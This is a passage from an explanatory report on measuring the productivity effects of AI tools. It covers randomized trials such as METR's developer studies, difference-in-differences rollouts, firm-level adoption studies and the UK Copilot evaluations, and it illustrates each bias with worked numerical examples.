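| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR (2026) saw a bigger problem in the growing number of developers who refused to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the refusals. Of the developers who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

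When people refuse to take part, the comparison among the remaining participants is still fair, but those participants expect less from AI than the people who refused. If their expectations are right, the trial understates the average gain. It also understates the gain if developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose AI cuts the time by 10 percent on 70 of 100 equally long tasks and by 60 percent on the other 30, for an average saving of 25 percent. If developers withhold 20 of those 30 tasks, the measured saving is about 16 percent, and randomizing the remaining 80 tasks can't correct this.

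Abandoned tasks are worse because they make the two groups of tasks differ after random assignment. Some of METR's developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. Suppose three tasks take 2, 4 and 12 hours without AI, and three similar ones take 2, 3 and 7 hours with it. AI cuts the average by a third, from 6 hours to 4. If the developer gives up on the 12-hour task, the average without AI falls to 3 hours, and AI appears to increase the average by a third.

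Developers who run AI agents can also find it hard to say how long a task took, because they often work on something else while they wait. Suppose a task would take a developer 40 minutes by hand. With an agent it takes 60 minutes, but the developer spends 15 of those minutes on it and 45 on other work. The task takes 50 percent longer with AI but uses 63 percent less of the developer's time. Reporting 60 minutes understates the benefit of AI, while reporting 15 overstates it if switching between tasks slowed the other work.

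METR called its estimates a likely lower bound on the true gain because refusal and withholding probably hide gains. That describes the direction of the bias, but the true gain could still be below 4 or 18 percent, since chance alone could produce estimates like these even if AI made no difference. METR also called its data only "very weak evidence" for how much the speedup had grown, because nobody knows how much AI would have helped on the missing tasks or for the missing developers.

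The lower bound assumes that developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, but developers in the first trial had badly misjudged AI's benefits. The blogger TFD (2026) examined this assumption in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI reduced completion time by 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, compared with 5 percent on the others. Developers' expectations therefore seem somewhat informative, although TFD did not calculate the uncertainty. Assuming that half of the developers and tasks were missing, and that AI would have been unusually helpful for them, TFD got a speedup of about 20 percent, compared with 6 percent in the full sample. TFD presents that figure as an illustration of how much selection could matter, not as a best guess.

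The estimated effect of AI on the original developers changed from a slowdown in the first trial to a speedup in the second, although *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the estimate as "essentially unchanged". The time they needed with AI, as a multiple of the time without it, fell from 1.19 to 0.82, or by 31 percent. A rough calculation that treats the two trials as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 50 percent for that fall. Better tools are a plausible cause, but the pay, the tasks and the group of developers had changed too.

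### Private tools and changing models

If people in the comparison group use AI privately, the two groups become more alike and the measured effect shrinks toward zero, whether AI helps or harms. This was rare in METR's first trial, with three violations in 54 screen recordings. An employer that can't watch its staff's screens may not know how common it is.

Suppose AI prevents 60 errors per 1,000 applications for the lender's officers who use it. In the trial, 90 percent of the officers with access use it, and 30 percent of the officers without access use a private chatbot that works equally well. The group with access then makes 36 fewer errors per 1,000 applications than the comparison group. Dividing 36 by the difference in use, 0.6, would give the correct effect of 60. But the lender's login records don't show private chatbot use. If the lender assumes that nobody in the comparison group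 used AI, it will divide by 0.9 and get 40.

Rewarding good performance makes a trial more realistic, but it also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat by using AI. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested giving participants laptops that block AI tools, and letting them admit after the trial, without penalty, that they used AI.

A vendor can also change the model during a trial without telling anyone. One interviewee had noticed the same model refusing more requests. If an update improves the tool, the trial understates the effect of the new version and overstates that of the old one. For example, if AI prevents 20 errors per 1,000 applications in the first half of a trial and 60 in the second, the average of 40 describes neither version. An update that makes the tool worse has the opposite effect. The order of work can also bias the result, because if staff do their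 AI tasks first and put off the rest, most of the AI tasks will involve the older version.

Paskov and colleagues rated nine problems by how much each stems from the nature of language models. In their view, only one, a change in the model during the study, is specific to these systems. Four others have precedents, but the usual remedies are no longer adequate: private use of AI and shared knowledge, the choice of comparison group, differences in skill with AI, and participants' expectations of the tool. For example, patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere, but anyone can open a chatbot. The remaining four are familiar problems that AI makes more common or more severe: recruiting the right people, measuring realistic tasks, documenting the study, and applying its results to later models.

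Their list does not include refusal or withholding as separate problems. Both are forms of selection, which also affected the computer wage studies. The problem grows as an AI tool improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

### Designs that reduce the need to work without AI

METR has proposed several replacements for its original design. One is a short, intensive trial, possibly with higher pay, since more people may accept a few days without AI than several months. Such a trial loses evidence on how people learn to use the tool and on results that take time to appear. It also becomes more expensive as AI improves. At $150 an hour, a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without it costs $300 in the AI group and $3,000 in the other.

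A trial can also give everyone the same fixed task, which prevents participants from withholding tasks that suit AI. This is less realistic than METR's first trial, in which developers did their own work on code they knew well. The result may also depend heavily on which task the researchers pick.

The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating once how long each task in a fixed set takes without AI, and then timing people on the tasks with every new model. Testing a model on 50 tasks that take about an hour each with AI would cost around $10,000. But the estimate replaces the comparison group. If experts estimate that a task takes 80 hours without AI and it actually takes 40, the calculated speedup is twice the true one.

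If a trial randomizes people instead of tasks, each participant works either always or never with AI. This reduces the withholding of tasks but increases refusals, since a participant may have to give up AI completely. The results are also less precise, because the trial no longer compares each person's work with and without AI.

In a random encouragement trial, all staff may use AI, and a random half get extra training or reminders. Few people have a reason to refuse. But the estimate leaves out the keenest users, who would use AI without encouragement, and the trial can require a very large sample. If 90 percent of staff already use AI and encouragement raises this to 95 percent, the trial needs 400 times as many people as one with full compliance.

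Comparing a new model with an older one avoids most refusals because everybody gets AI. METR's November 2026 research note, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, reports a pilot of this design. Participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

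The pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, because

speed with new model / speed without AI = (speed with new model / speed with old model) × (speed with old model / speed without AI)

The pilot estimates only the first factor on the right, the speed of people with Fable 5 relative to people with Opus 4.6, at 1.8. If people with Opus 4.6 are twice as fast as people without AI, people with Fable 5 are 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 halves people's speed, people with Fable 5 are still slower than people without AI, at 0.9 times the speed. Multiplying the 1.8 by a figure from an older trial is valid only if that trial tested Opus 4.6 and had similar people and tasks.

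The speed ratio also depends on how progress slows as the easy improvements run out. Suppose participants with the older model cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 21 after 4.4 hours, and to 20 after 8 hours. If participants with the newer model reach 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, they count as 1.8 times as fast, although their script runs only one minute faster than the other group's at that point.

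A lender that already uses AI and is deciding whether to pay for an upgrade is right to compare the new model with the old one. But that comparison can't support a claim that AI has improved its lending.

### From speed to decisions

METR's trials measured time, so their estimates don't show whether the lender's officers will make better decisions with AI. An officer may take longer because the AI points out something worth checking, or finish sooner because they have stopped checking.

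Refusals also bias a trial of decisions in a less certain direction than a trial of coding speed. Developers who refuse to work without AI probably do save time with it, even if they misjudge how much. A loan officer may refuse to work without it because it makes the job easier, even though they approve worse loans with it. If such officers stay out of the trial, it will overstate the benefit of AI. Officers also get little feedback to correct their beliefs about the tool, since a loan may default years after they approve it.

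Some of the other problems are easier to solve at a lender than among volunteer developers. The lender's software can randomize every application on arrival, so officers can't choose which ones enter the trial. They could still delay difficult applications or pass them to colleagues who have AI. The lender should therefore analyze every application in its originally assigned group and count those that remain undecided. Running several agents at once matters less for the measurement, because the lender can record defaults without working out how much time an officer spent on each task. It may still affect decisions if it divides the officer's attention.

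Model changes are harder to handle in a trial of decisions than in a trial of programming. A programming task ends within hours, but a loan may take years to default, and by then the vendor will probably have replaced the model used in the decision. The lender can ask the vendor to keep one version fixed while officers make the trial's decisions, and record the version used for each loan. It will then know which model the result applies to, but will need new evidence before applying it to the current model.

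## When access cannot be randomized: rollouts and comparisons of firms

Many organizations give AI to some of their staff before anyone plans an evaluation, and a government can't randomly assign it to thousands of firms. Researchers then look for teams or firms that adopted the technology at different times and use the late adopters as a comparison group. How far we can trust the result depends on why some adopted it earlier than others.

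### Emergency calls in Pennsylvania

In the 1990s, many American counties upgraded the systems that handle calls to 911, the emergency number. The upgraded system, enhanced 911, looks up the caller's phone number in a database of locations and shows the address on the call taker's screen almost at once. This helps when callers panic or don't know where they are. It also gives the call taker more time to ask how serious the emergency is and choose a suitable ambulance. Like many AI tools, the system gives staff better information and leaves the decisions to them.

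*The Adoption and Impact of Advanced Emergency Response Services* (Athey and Stern, 2000) studied 24,664 heart patients taken to hospital by ambulance in 1995. After dispatch, ambulances took an average of 8.8 minutes to arrive in counties with enhanced 911 and 10.9 minutes in counties with no 911 service. But 7.3 percent of patients died in the counties with enhanced 911, and 6.5 percent in those without 911.

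Counties with enhanced 911 also had more people, higher incomes and larger health budgets. About 12 percent of their patients had a cardiac arrest, compared with 5 percent in counties without 911. The death rates cover only patients with a hospital record, so if faster ambulances bring in people who would otherwise have died at home, hospital deaths may rise even though fewer people die overall.

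Some reasons for adopting bias the comparison more than others. In a national sample, counties with many supporters of Ross Perot, a presidential candidate who favored limited government, had less advanced systems. Voting habits probably have little effect on heart attack survival. But in small counties, one motivated official was often responsible for early adoption, and that official may also have improved ambulances or training.

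When the researchers controlled for patient and county characteristics, they found no clear effect on deaths. They also looked at the few counties that changed systems during the year. In the one that moved from basic to enhanced 911, ambulances arrived 14 percent faster afterwards. This comparison removes any fixed difference between counties, but it uses data from only one county.

Almost half of Pennsylvania's 67 counties changed their 911 technology between 1994 and 1996. Using data from all three years, Athey and Stern (2002), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Emergency Health Care Outcomes*, estimated that enhanced 911 reduced hospital charges and raised the short-term survival of cardiac patients by about 1 percent, from a base of 96.2 percent. That increase would cut early deaths from 38 to about 28 per 1,000 patients, a large effect for a faster dispatch system.

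They also scored patients' health when the ambulance arrived. This is a good outcome to use because hospital improvements made in the same year could not have affected it. Counties might also have introduced a new protocol for call takers to give medical instructions by phone, which could have biased the results, but controlling for the protocol did not change them. If a county bought better ambulances at the same time, that could still produce a false effect.

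### Difference-in-differences

Suppose the lender gives its AI tool to some branches and not to others.

| | Default rate before | Default rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches with AI | 10% | 8% | −2 points |
| Other branches | 9% | 8.5% | −0.5 points |
| Difference | 1 point | −0.5 points | −1.5 points |

A before-and-after comparison attributes the full 2-point fall to AI, while comparing the two groups afterwards gives an effect of only half a point. Difference-in-differences assumes that without AI, the default rate in the AI branches would have fallen by half a point, as it did elsewhere. The counterfactual rate is then 9.5 percent, and the estimated effect is a fall of 1.5 points.

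In the notation of potential outcomes, let ΔY(0) be the change in a branch's default rate if it doesn't get the tool. Then

estimate = effect on branches with AI + {E[ΔY(0) | D = 1] − E[ΔY(0) | D = 0]}

The term in braces is selection bias in changes, and the parallel-trends assumption is that it is zero. The AI branches can start out worse, as they did here, as long as, without AI, they would have improved at the same rate as the others.

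A small violation can change the conclusion. The estimated effect is 1.5 points, and the lender needs 1.2 to break even. If the AI branches would have improved by 0.3 points more than the others even without AI, the estimate falls to 1.2 points, and the lender only breaks even.

The assumption also depends on whether changes are measured in percentage points or in percentages. The other branches' default rate fell by half a point, which is a fall of 5.6 percent. If the AI branches' rate would have fallen by the same percentage without AI, the counterfactual is 9.44 percent and the effect is 1.44 points. The choice of scale hardly matters for the lender, but it matters a great deal when one shop sells 100 times as much as another, because the same percentage growth is then a very different amount of money for each shop.

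Researchers usually check whether outcomes in the two groups followed the same trend before anyone had the tool. Suppose the lender estimates the difference in earlier trends at zero, with a standard error of 0.5 points a year. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 1, so the data can't exclude a difference large enough to explain most of the 1.5-point estimate. If the trends truly differed by 0.3 points a year, a test this imprecise would detect the difference only 9 percent of the time. The lender should report the interval and calculate how much of the estimate would remain if the true difference were at the end least favorable to the tool.

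Even a precise check of earlier trends covers only the period before the rollout. It would not detect a new regional manager bringing in AI and stricter credit rules in the same month. The lender may also give AI first to branches that have just had an unlucky year, whose default rates would probably have fallen anyway.

Comparisons between firms raise the same concerns. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *How Organizations Use AI* that American public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for organizations, were larger and more valuable than others and spent more on research. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of advantages that stay constant, but not the effect of adopters already growing faster. Some of the companies without ChatGPT Enterprise may also use AI from other providers, which blurs the difference between the groups, as private chatbots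 do in a trial.

### When adoption is spread over time

Organizations seldom adopt a tool in every branch on the same date. A common regression for staggered adoption includes a term for each branch, a term for each year and a variable for whether the branch has AI that year. The resulting estimate can be badly wrong if the effect of AI grows after a branch adopts it.

Suppose that without AI, two branches would each have a default rate of 10 percent every year. The tool lowers the rate by 1 percentage point in its first year of use and by 3 points in its second.

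| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch A, adopts in year 2 | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| Branch B, adopts in year 3 | 10% | 10% | 9% |

When A adopts, its default rate falls by 1 point while B's stays the same, so the estimated effect is correctly −1. When B adopts, its rate also falls by 1 point, but A's falls by 2 in the same year. With A as the comparison, AI appears to have raised defaults at B by 1 point. The regression averages the two comparisons and gives an estimate of zero, although AI reduced defaults wherever the lender used it.

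The error comes from using a branch as a comparison while its results are still responding to AI. It wouldn't arise if the full effect appeared immediately and then stayed constant, but the benefits of AI often take time to appear, as the J-curve suggests. Newer methods avoid the problem by comparing adopters only with branches that don't have the tool yet. They would recover the first-year effect at A but not the second-year effect, because by then every branch has AI.

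Analysts also need the right adoption date. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), a study of software projects on GitHub, dated adoption to the first month in which an AI agent submitted code to a project. The main dataset began in December 2024, so the researchers searched submissions back to January 2024 for earlier agent activity. Dating adoption too late would have counted some months with AI as months without it, hiding part of any effect.

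Evaluators should explain why each branch adopted the tool when it did. If the lender's installers worked through the branches in alphabetical order, early and late branches probably had similar prospects. If managers had to request the tool, the early branches may have had the most ambitious managers. Evaluators could run the same regression in both cases, and its output would not show how the order of adoption was determined.

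### A rollout in customer support

The best-known field study of generative AI at work, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, examined customer-support agents. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) correctly describes it as a staggered deployment, though people sometimes call it a randomized trial. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that productivity rose by 14 to 15 percent on average and by 34 percent among novices.

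Ni and colleagues' main measure in the Alibaba trial was the number of problems agents resolved per hour. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems resolved changed little on average. The study is therefore good evidence that agents did more work, but not that they chose better solutions.

In any rollout of this kind, a gain among novices is hard to attribute to AI because novices also improve quickly without it. Suppose a new agent without AI resolves 2 problems an hour in the first month and 2.6 an hour six months later. If the teams that get AI first are mostly recent hires and the comparison teams are mostly veterans, this ordinary learning would look like a 30 percent effect of AI. The analyst has to compare novices who have the tool with equally new agents who don't have it yet.

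Changes in staff and customers can also distort the comparison. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that fewer workers quit when they had the assistant. If struggling agents stay because of AI, the average performance of the group with AI may fall even though each agent improves, so the analyst should follow the same individuals. Similarly, if a company began sending harder cases to agents with AI, the tool would look worse than it is. At Alibaba, the same algorithm matched customers to agents throughout the trial.

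The larger gains for weaker agents are more credible because a similar pattern appeared under random assignment at Alibaba. The average gain is less likely to carry over. Ni and colleagues point out that the earlier study covered fairly long and complex technical-support conversations between businesses, while Alibaba's agents handle short, standardized chats with shoppers.

### From more code to more software

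Agents who resolve more problems per hour are producing what their employer wants, but in other jobs one person's output is only a step toward the final product. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026, to study how AI affects these steps. The records come from Jellyfish, a company that helps firms track their software engineers' work.

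The researchers used difference-in-differences with staggered adoption. They separately studied assistants, which suggest code as an engineer works, and agents, which carry out longer tasks with less supervision.

| Measure of code | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | 12% | 30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | 9% | 20% |
| Pull requests (code submitted for review) | 5% | 23% |

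All three effects of agents were statistically significant, but the only significant effect of assistants was on commits. The figures compare whole firms, so they include engineers who rarely used the tools.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks and larger projects that firms marked as complete in their planning software. A task counted only after its code was in use. Agents had small positive effects on both measures, but neither effect was statistically significant, and the estimates ruled out a rise in output of more than 12 percent.

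Pass-through is the share of a gain on single tasks that shows up in the output or profit of the organization:

pass-through = percentage rise in the organization's output / percentage rise in output on the task

If output rose by at most 12 percent while engineers wrote 30 percent more lines of code, pass-through was at most 12 / 30, or 40 percent. The limit rises to 52 percent if code is measured in pull requests and 60 percent if it is measured in commits. These limits are uncertain because the calculation treats the estimated gains in code as exact. Lines of code are the least convincing measure, because an AI agent may use more lines than an engineer would to do the same thing.

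Chen and Stratton attribute the low pass-through of agents to code review, in which engineers check each other's work. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. Suppose a team writes 100 changes a week and its reviewers have time for 110. With agents, the team writes 130, but each change takes 5 percent longer to review, so the reviewers can handle only about 105. Finished work therefore rises by about 5 percent, and pass-through is about 16 percent. Hiring another reviewer would raise pass-through, so a low figure may be a reason to reorganize rather than to abandon the tool.

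Demirer, Musolff and Yang found human bottlenecks in software production. In their study, AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, the number of projects by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* The increase in releases was therefore about 17 percent as large as the increase in coding activity. The researchers also found a moderate increase in new apps on four major app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

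Quartz (2026) notes that this study did not cover software that companies build for internal use, and that the gap between code and releases might exist partly because releases lag behind code. Chen and Stratton's data partly address the first limitation because they include work inside companies. They don't settle the second, because autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025, less than a year before the data end.

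### When a null result refutes a claim

Chen and Stratton's result is precise enough to contradict a vendor's claim that agents will raise a typical firm's software output by 20 percent, but not a claim of 5 percent.

They found no significant effect of agents on total or engineering employment, but their estimate for engineers was much less precise. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total employment, but only a fall of more than 13.8 percent for engineers. Agents may therefore still have led firms to cut 10 percent of their engineers. If engineers make up a quarter of staff, such a cut would reduce total employment by 2.5 percent, which they could not rule out either.

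A precise estimate can still be biased. If firms bought agents when their projects were falling behind, a real gain in output could look like no change. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on how long firms took to complete security checks, legal approval and small pilots, and that these delays had little to do with growth. This plausibly explains why one firm adopted a few months before another, but not why some firms started the process earlier or never started it.

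Counting completed tasks could also miss a gain if engineers with AI completed larger tasks rather than more of them. The researchers used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer and found no sign that tasks had become longer. Chen and Stratton's earlier post, *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, explains that the firms in their data had opted into the research. Firms that track their engineers closely and share the data may not be typical.

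### Merchants who chose to adopt

*AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger estimate for small online shops. It studies a leading Chinese e-commerce platform that added generative AI to the software merchants use to run their shops. From April 2024, merchants could use it to create product images, videos and titles. From July, it also produced performance reports, suggested products and helped with customer service. Each merchant got one free month and then paid 99 yuan (about $14) a month.

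Barwick and colleagues estimate that adopting AI raised monthly sales by 51.6 percent among merchants with annual sales below 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The number of orders rose by 47.0 percent, which implies that the average order grew by only 3 percent. The researchers could see which merchants used AI and when, so they didn't have to rely on surveys, but the merchants chose whether and when to sign up.

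The researchers combined difference-in-differences with matching, which pairs each adopter with non-adopters that looked similar beforehand, for example in size and recent growth. Matching can't account for plans that don't appear in the records. A merchant about to launch a product line has a good reason to try a tool that creates product images. If 30 percent of adopters would have doubled their sales anyway, compared with 5 percent of the matched non-adopters, the bias would be 25 percentage points, or about half the estimated effect.

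Some of the other results support a real effect. Adopters posted more product content, changed their listings more often and spent less staff time on each order. The gains were largest for merchants with high costs relative to sales, and in markets where demand was hard to predict. AI could plausibly produce these patterns, but a shop expanding for another reason would also post more content, and it might need less staff time per order because it has more orders.

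### What an instrument can add

Barwick and colleagues report that instrumental-variable estimates confirm their results. An instrument is useful when adopters know something the analyst doesn't. As with the lender's random offer, the analyst compares merchants whom the instrument pushes toward adoption with the others, and divides the gap in their sales by the gap in their adoption rates. Unless a lottery assigns the instrument, the analyst also has to argue that it is unrelated to other causes of sales.

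Athey and Stern's study of ambulance records from 1995 illustrates the appeal and the difficulty of using instrumental variables. In an ordinary regression, longer rides to hospital were associated with fewer deaths, because crews don't rush patients with mild symptoms. When Athey and Stern used the level of 911 service and other county characteristics as instruments for response time, longer rides were associated with more deaths. But the estimates for the trip to the patient and the trip to hospital were not significant at the 5 percent level. The instruments also included income and crime, which may affect survival in ways unrelated to response time. Athey and Stern called the results preliminary.

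A poor instrument can reproduce the bias it is supposed to remove. Suppose an analyst uses AI's popularity among other merchants in the same product category as an instrument for a merchant's own adoption, because merchants copy their competitors. Suppose also that the AI tool has no effect on sales. In a booming category, 30 percent of merchants adopt it, compared with 10 percent elsewhere, and sales grow by an extra 10 percent for unrelated reasons. Dividing that 10 percent by the 0.2 gap in adoption gives a false effect of 50 percent. An instrument that barely changes adoption also tends to give a result close to the ordinary regression. Agreement between the two methods is therefore convincing only if the instrument strongly affects adoption and is unrelated to merchants' prospects.

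### Sales taken from other shops

Difference-in-differences can exaggerate a gain if adopters take customers from the comparison group. Suppose half of all shops adopt, every shop starts with sales of 100, and each adopter takes 20 from a different non-adopter. Adopters now sell 120 and non-adopters sell 80. The estimated effect is 50 percent, although total sales have not changed. If only a tenth of shops adopt, the losses are spread over more non-adopters, and the same gain of 20 per adopter gives an estimate of about 23 percent.

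Barwick and colleagues conclude that AI expanded markets rather than only moving sales between shops. In product categories where buyers and sellers had less information about each other before AI was introduced, existing firms sold more, more firms entered and more new products appeared. This is the right kind of evidence, but it depends on another parallel-trends assumption, that these categories would have grown like the rest without AI. Even if they did gain from AI, some of the extra spending may have come from other categories or platforms.

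### What would make so large a number believable

The subscription's low price is a reason to doubt the 51.6 percent rise in sales. Suppose a shop sells 20,000 yuan of goods a month and keeps 10 percent as profit. A rise that large would add about 1,030 yuan to its monthly profit, ten times the subscription price. Nearly every merchant who understood this would sign up and keep paying. If many stop after the free month, either they fail to notice a large gain or the gain is smaller for them. The platform could also check whether sales fall when merchants lose access.

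Fang, Yuan and colleagues ran randomized experiments at another online retailer and found that AI raised sales by at most 16.3 percent in any one workflow. Reaching 51.6 percent would take nearly three independent gains of that size. A system that covers six business functions could produce them, and small shops may have more to gain, but gains that large would be hard to achieve.

An estimate of this size would be easier to believe if adopters and similar shops had followed the same trend for many months and diverged only after adoption, with visits rising before orders. It would be more convincing still if something outside merchants' control had determined when they adopted. The platform could offer a random group of merchants six free months and compare the whole group with merchants who got the normal offer. It could also vary the share of merchants who get the free months from one product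 category to another, to measure sales taken from competitors.

### Danish firms and their own past

Economists at Denmark's central bank studied a smaller effect and were more cautious about its cause. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) combined a survey of firms' AI use with monthly records of every wage payment in the country. They identified firms that first used AI in 2023 and estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022. They then measured how far each firm's employment departed from that trend and compared adopters with firms in the same industry that reported no AI use.

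Relative to those firms, adopters were 6 percent below their earlier path after two years and 11 percent below it by late 2025. The gap came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people. At adopters, employment was about 25 percent below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7 percent below trend in other occupations.

Unlike ordinary difference-in-differences, this method allows adopters to have been growing faster than other firms. But it assumes that without AI, both groups would have departed equally from their earlier paths. Suppose both groups grew by 5 percent a year before 2023, and non-adopters continued to do so. If adopters had already decided to slow their growth to 1 percent a year, they would be 11 percent below their earlier path after three years without cutting any jobs.

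The usual check on earlier trends is also less informative here, because Bonin and colleagues fitted each group's path to the period before 2023. They found that both groups followed their paths almost identically in that period, but the fitting partly guaranteed a close match. Two years is also a short record for projecting three more, especially since firms were still recovering from the pandemic.

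The economists think a firm's use of AI and its employment probably both follow from a broader strategy, and they do not claim that AI caused the gap. Their result also doesn't show whether the firms made better decisions, since a smaller workforce may reflect efficiency or lost business. About half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable.

Studies like this one may soon be harder to repeat. The share of surveyed Danish firms using AI rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2025. Bonin and colleagues argue that the firms that still don't use it are no longer a credible comparison group.

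### Ranking comparisons by their assumptions

We can judge the strength of evidence better by asking how AI reached its users and what we then have to assume than by the method's name. Difference-in-differences can be used whether access was assigned by lottery or chosen freely, and an instrument can be a random offer or a manager's survey answer. The table starts with the least demanding assumption.

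| How users got AI | What we have to assume | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery decided who went first | Users kept to the order, and their use did not affect those still waiting | The lender draws lots among its branches |
| Delays decided who went first | The delays had nothing to do with how results would have changed | Chen and Stratton |
| Users chose, and researchers matched them with similar non-users | Nothing missing from the records affected both adoption and growth | Barwick and colleagues |
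| Users chose, and researchers projected each firm's earlier path | Adopters and others would have departed equally from their paths | Bonin and colleagues |
| Users chose, and researchers compared them with non-users at one time | The two groups would have had the same results without AI | Jellyfish |

Whether matching or projection is safer depends on the available records. A long and stable record makes projection safer, while a good record of why firms adopted makes matching safer.

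Jellyfish compared 18 of its own developers who used an AI code reviewer with 54 who did not. The users completed 108 percent more pull requests each. Jellyfish acknowledged that selection might play a role but thought the gap was too large and lasting to be explained by selection alone. But we would also expect a lasting gap if the users were already more productive. The users' pull requests averaged 268 lines, compared with 1,481 for the others, so on average they each submitted over 60 percent fewer lines. They may mostly have divided their work into smaller pull requests.

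The lender can often get stronger evidence with little extra work. If it can train only 20 of its 80 branches each quarter, it could choose the order by lottery. The last branches would then wait nine months longer than the first. That is enough time to compare how officers decide, but many of the loans would still be too new for defaults to show up.

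## Checking who measured and how

Even a lottery among branches can lead to a misleading claim if the vendor decides which results to publish. Before judging a study's design, a reader should find out about the people behind it. The lender could put five questions to the vendor of its tool:

- Who chose the outcome? A vendor may report how fast officers work because default rates did not improve.
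- Who paid? A sponsor can get a favorable result without falsifying anything, for example by funding a comparison with officers who don't even have a credit score.
- Who could stop publication? If the vendor could, the published trials may be the lucky ones.
- Who else can see the data? Someone outside the company could repeat the calculation and try other assumptions.
- Did the researchers register the outcome and the analysis in advance? A dated public plan shows whether they changed either one after seeing the results.

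Suppose a vendor runs ten fair trials of a useless tool at ten lenders, each with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. By chance alone, the best of the ten will on average show defaults falling by about 1.2 points, which is our lender's break-even effect. If the vendor publishes only that trial, a reader could find nothing wrong with its design, but a public register would show that there were nine others.

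### Twenty-six minutes a day

The UK government's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, show why these questions matter. In the largest trial, 20,000 staff at 12 public bodies received licences for the last three months of 2024. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

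That figure comes from a survey near the end of the trial. Users chose a range for how much time they thought Copilot saved them each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The evaluators took the middle of each range and counted the highest as 60 minutes. Nobody timed any work, and there was no comparison group. Each user had to guess how long the same work would have taken without AI, and developers in METR's study got that guess badly wrong.

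Only 7,115 people, or 36 percent of those with licences, answered the survey, and they were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Two percent of them had never used it, while Microsoft's usage data suggest that about 20 percent of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. The average falls to about 18 minutes if the people who didn't answer saved half as much time, and to about 9 if they saved none.

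The Government Digital Service warned readers that the savings were self-reported, but the warning was easily lost when others repeated the result. Horton (2025), in *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot*, reported the saving of 26 minutes a day alongside the government's target of £45 billion a year in productivity savings. Microsoft described the result as 26 minutes a day less spent on administration. It also advertised a webinar, *Unlocking Government Productivity with AI*, where its staff and the government's evaluators would jointly present the findings.

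The evaluators also had an interest in the result, since they ran the trial as part of a government effort to increase the use of AI. This doesn't mean anyone distorted the figure, but it is more important that others can check it when both the seller and the evaluator would welcome a large number.

### Why one department's null result settles little

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 bodies, published its own, less favourable evaluation, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It covers 1,000 licences, of which about 70 percent went to volunteers and 30 percent to a random sample of staff. The department asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

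The department then made a useful correction by counting the time spent as a loss if a user threw away Copilot's output or did a task only because Copilot was available. The table gives the average hours saved per task.

| Task | As reported | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

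Users believed they had saved an hour and a half on each image, but many were images they didn't use or would not otherwise have made. The survey that produced the 26-minute figure did not correct for this.

The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot summarized reports in 13 minutes instead of 42, and did it better. They made slides faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for the others. They were slower and less accurate at data analysis, although the diaries had shown a time saving. With only two or three people in each group, these differences could easily reflect individual skill.

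The evaluators found no evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. The headline of Civil Service World's *Copilot* was "no productivity improvement", which is a much stronger claim. The Department for Business and Trade explained that productivity was not a key aim and that it had collected little data on it. The department had no measurements from before the pilot and used its comparison group only for the set tasks and for interviews with six people.

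A study's failure to find evidence of a gain counts strongly against the gain only if the study would probably have detected it. Suppose we think there is a 50 percent chance that Copilot raised the department's productivity. An evaluation like this one might have had a 95 percent chance of finding no evidence if Copilot did raise productivity, and a 100 percent chance if it didn't. The result should then lower our estimate only from 50 percent to 0.475 / 0.975, or about 49 percent.

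The department could have learned more from the licences it gave out at random by measuring the same outcomes for staff who were picked and staff who were not, who would have made a fair comparison group. Instead it relied on the diaries, and only 54 of the 300 usable ones came from people who got their licence at random. Their response rate was about 18 percent, compared with about 35 percent among volunteers.

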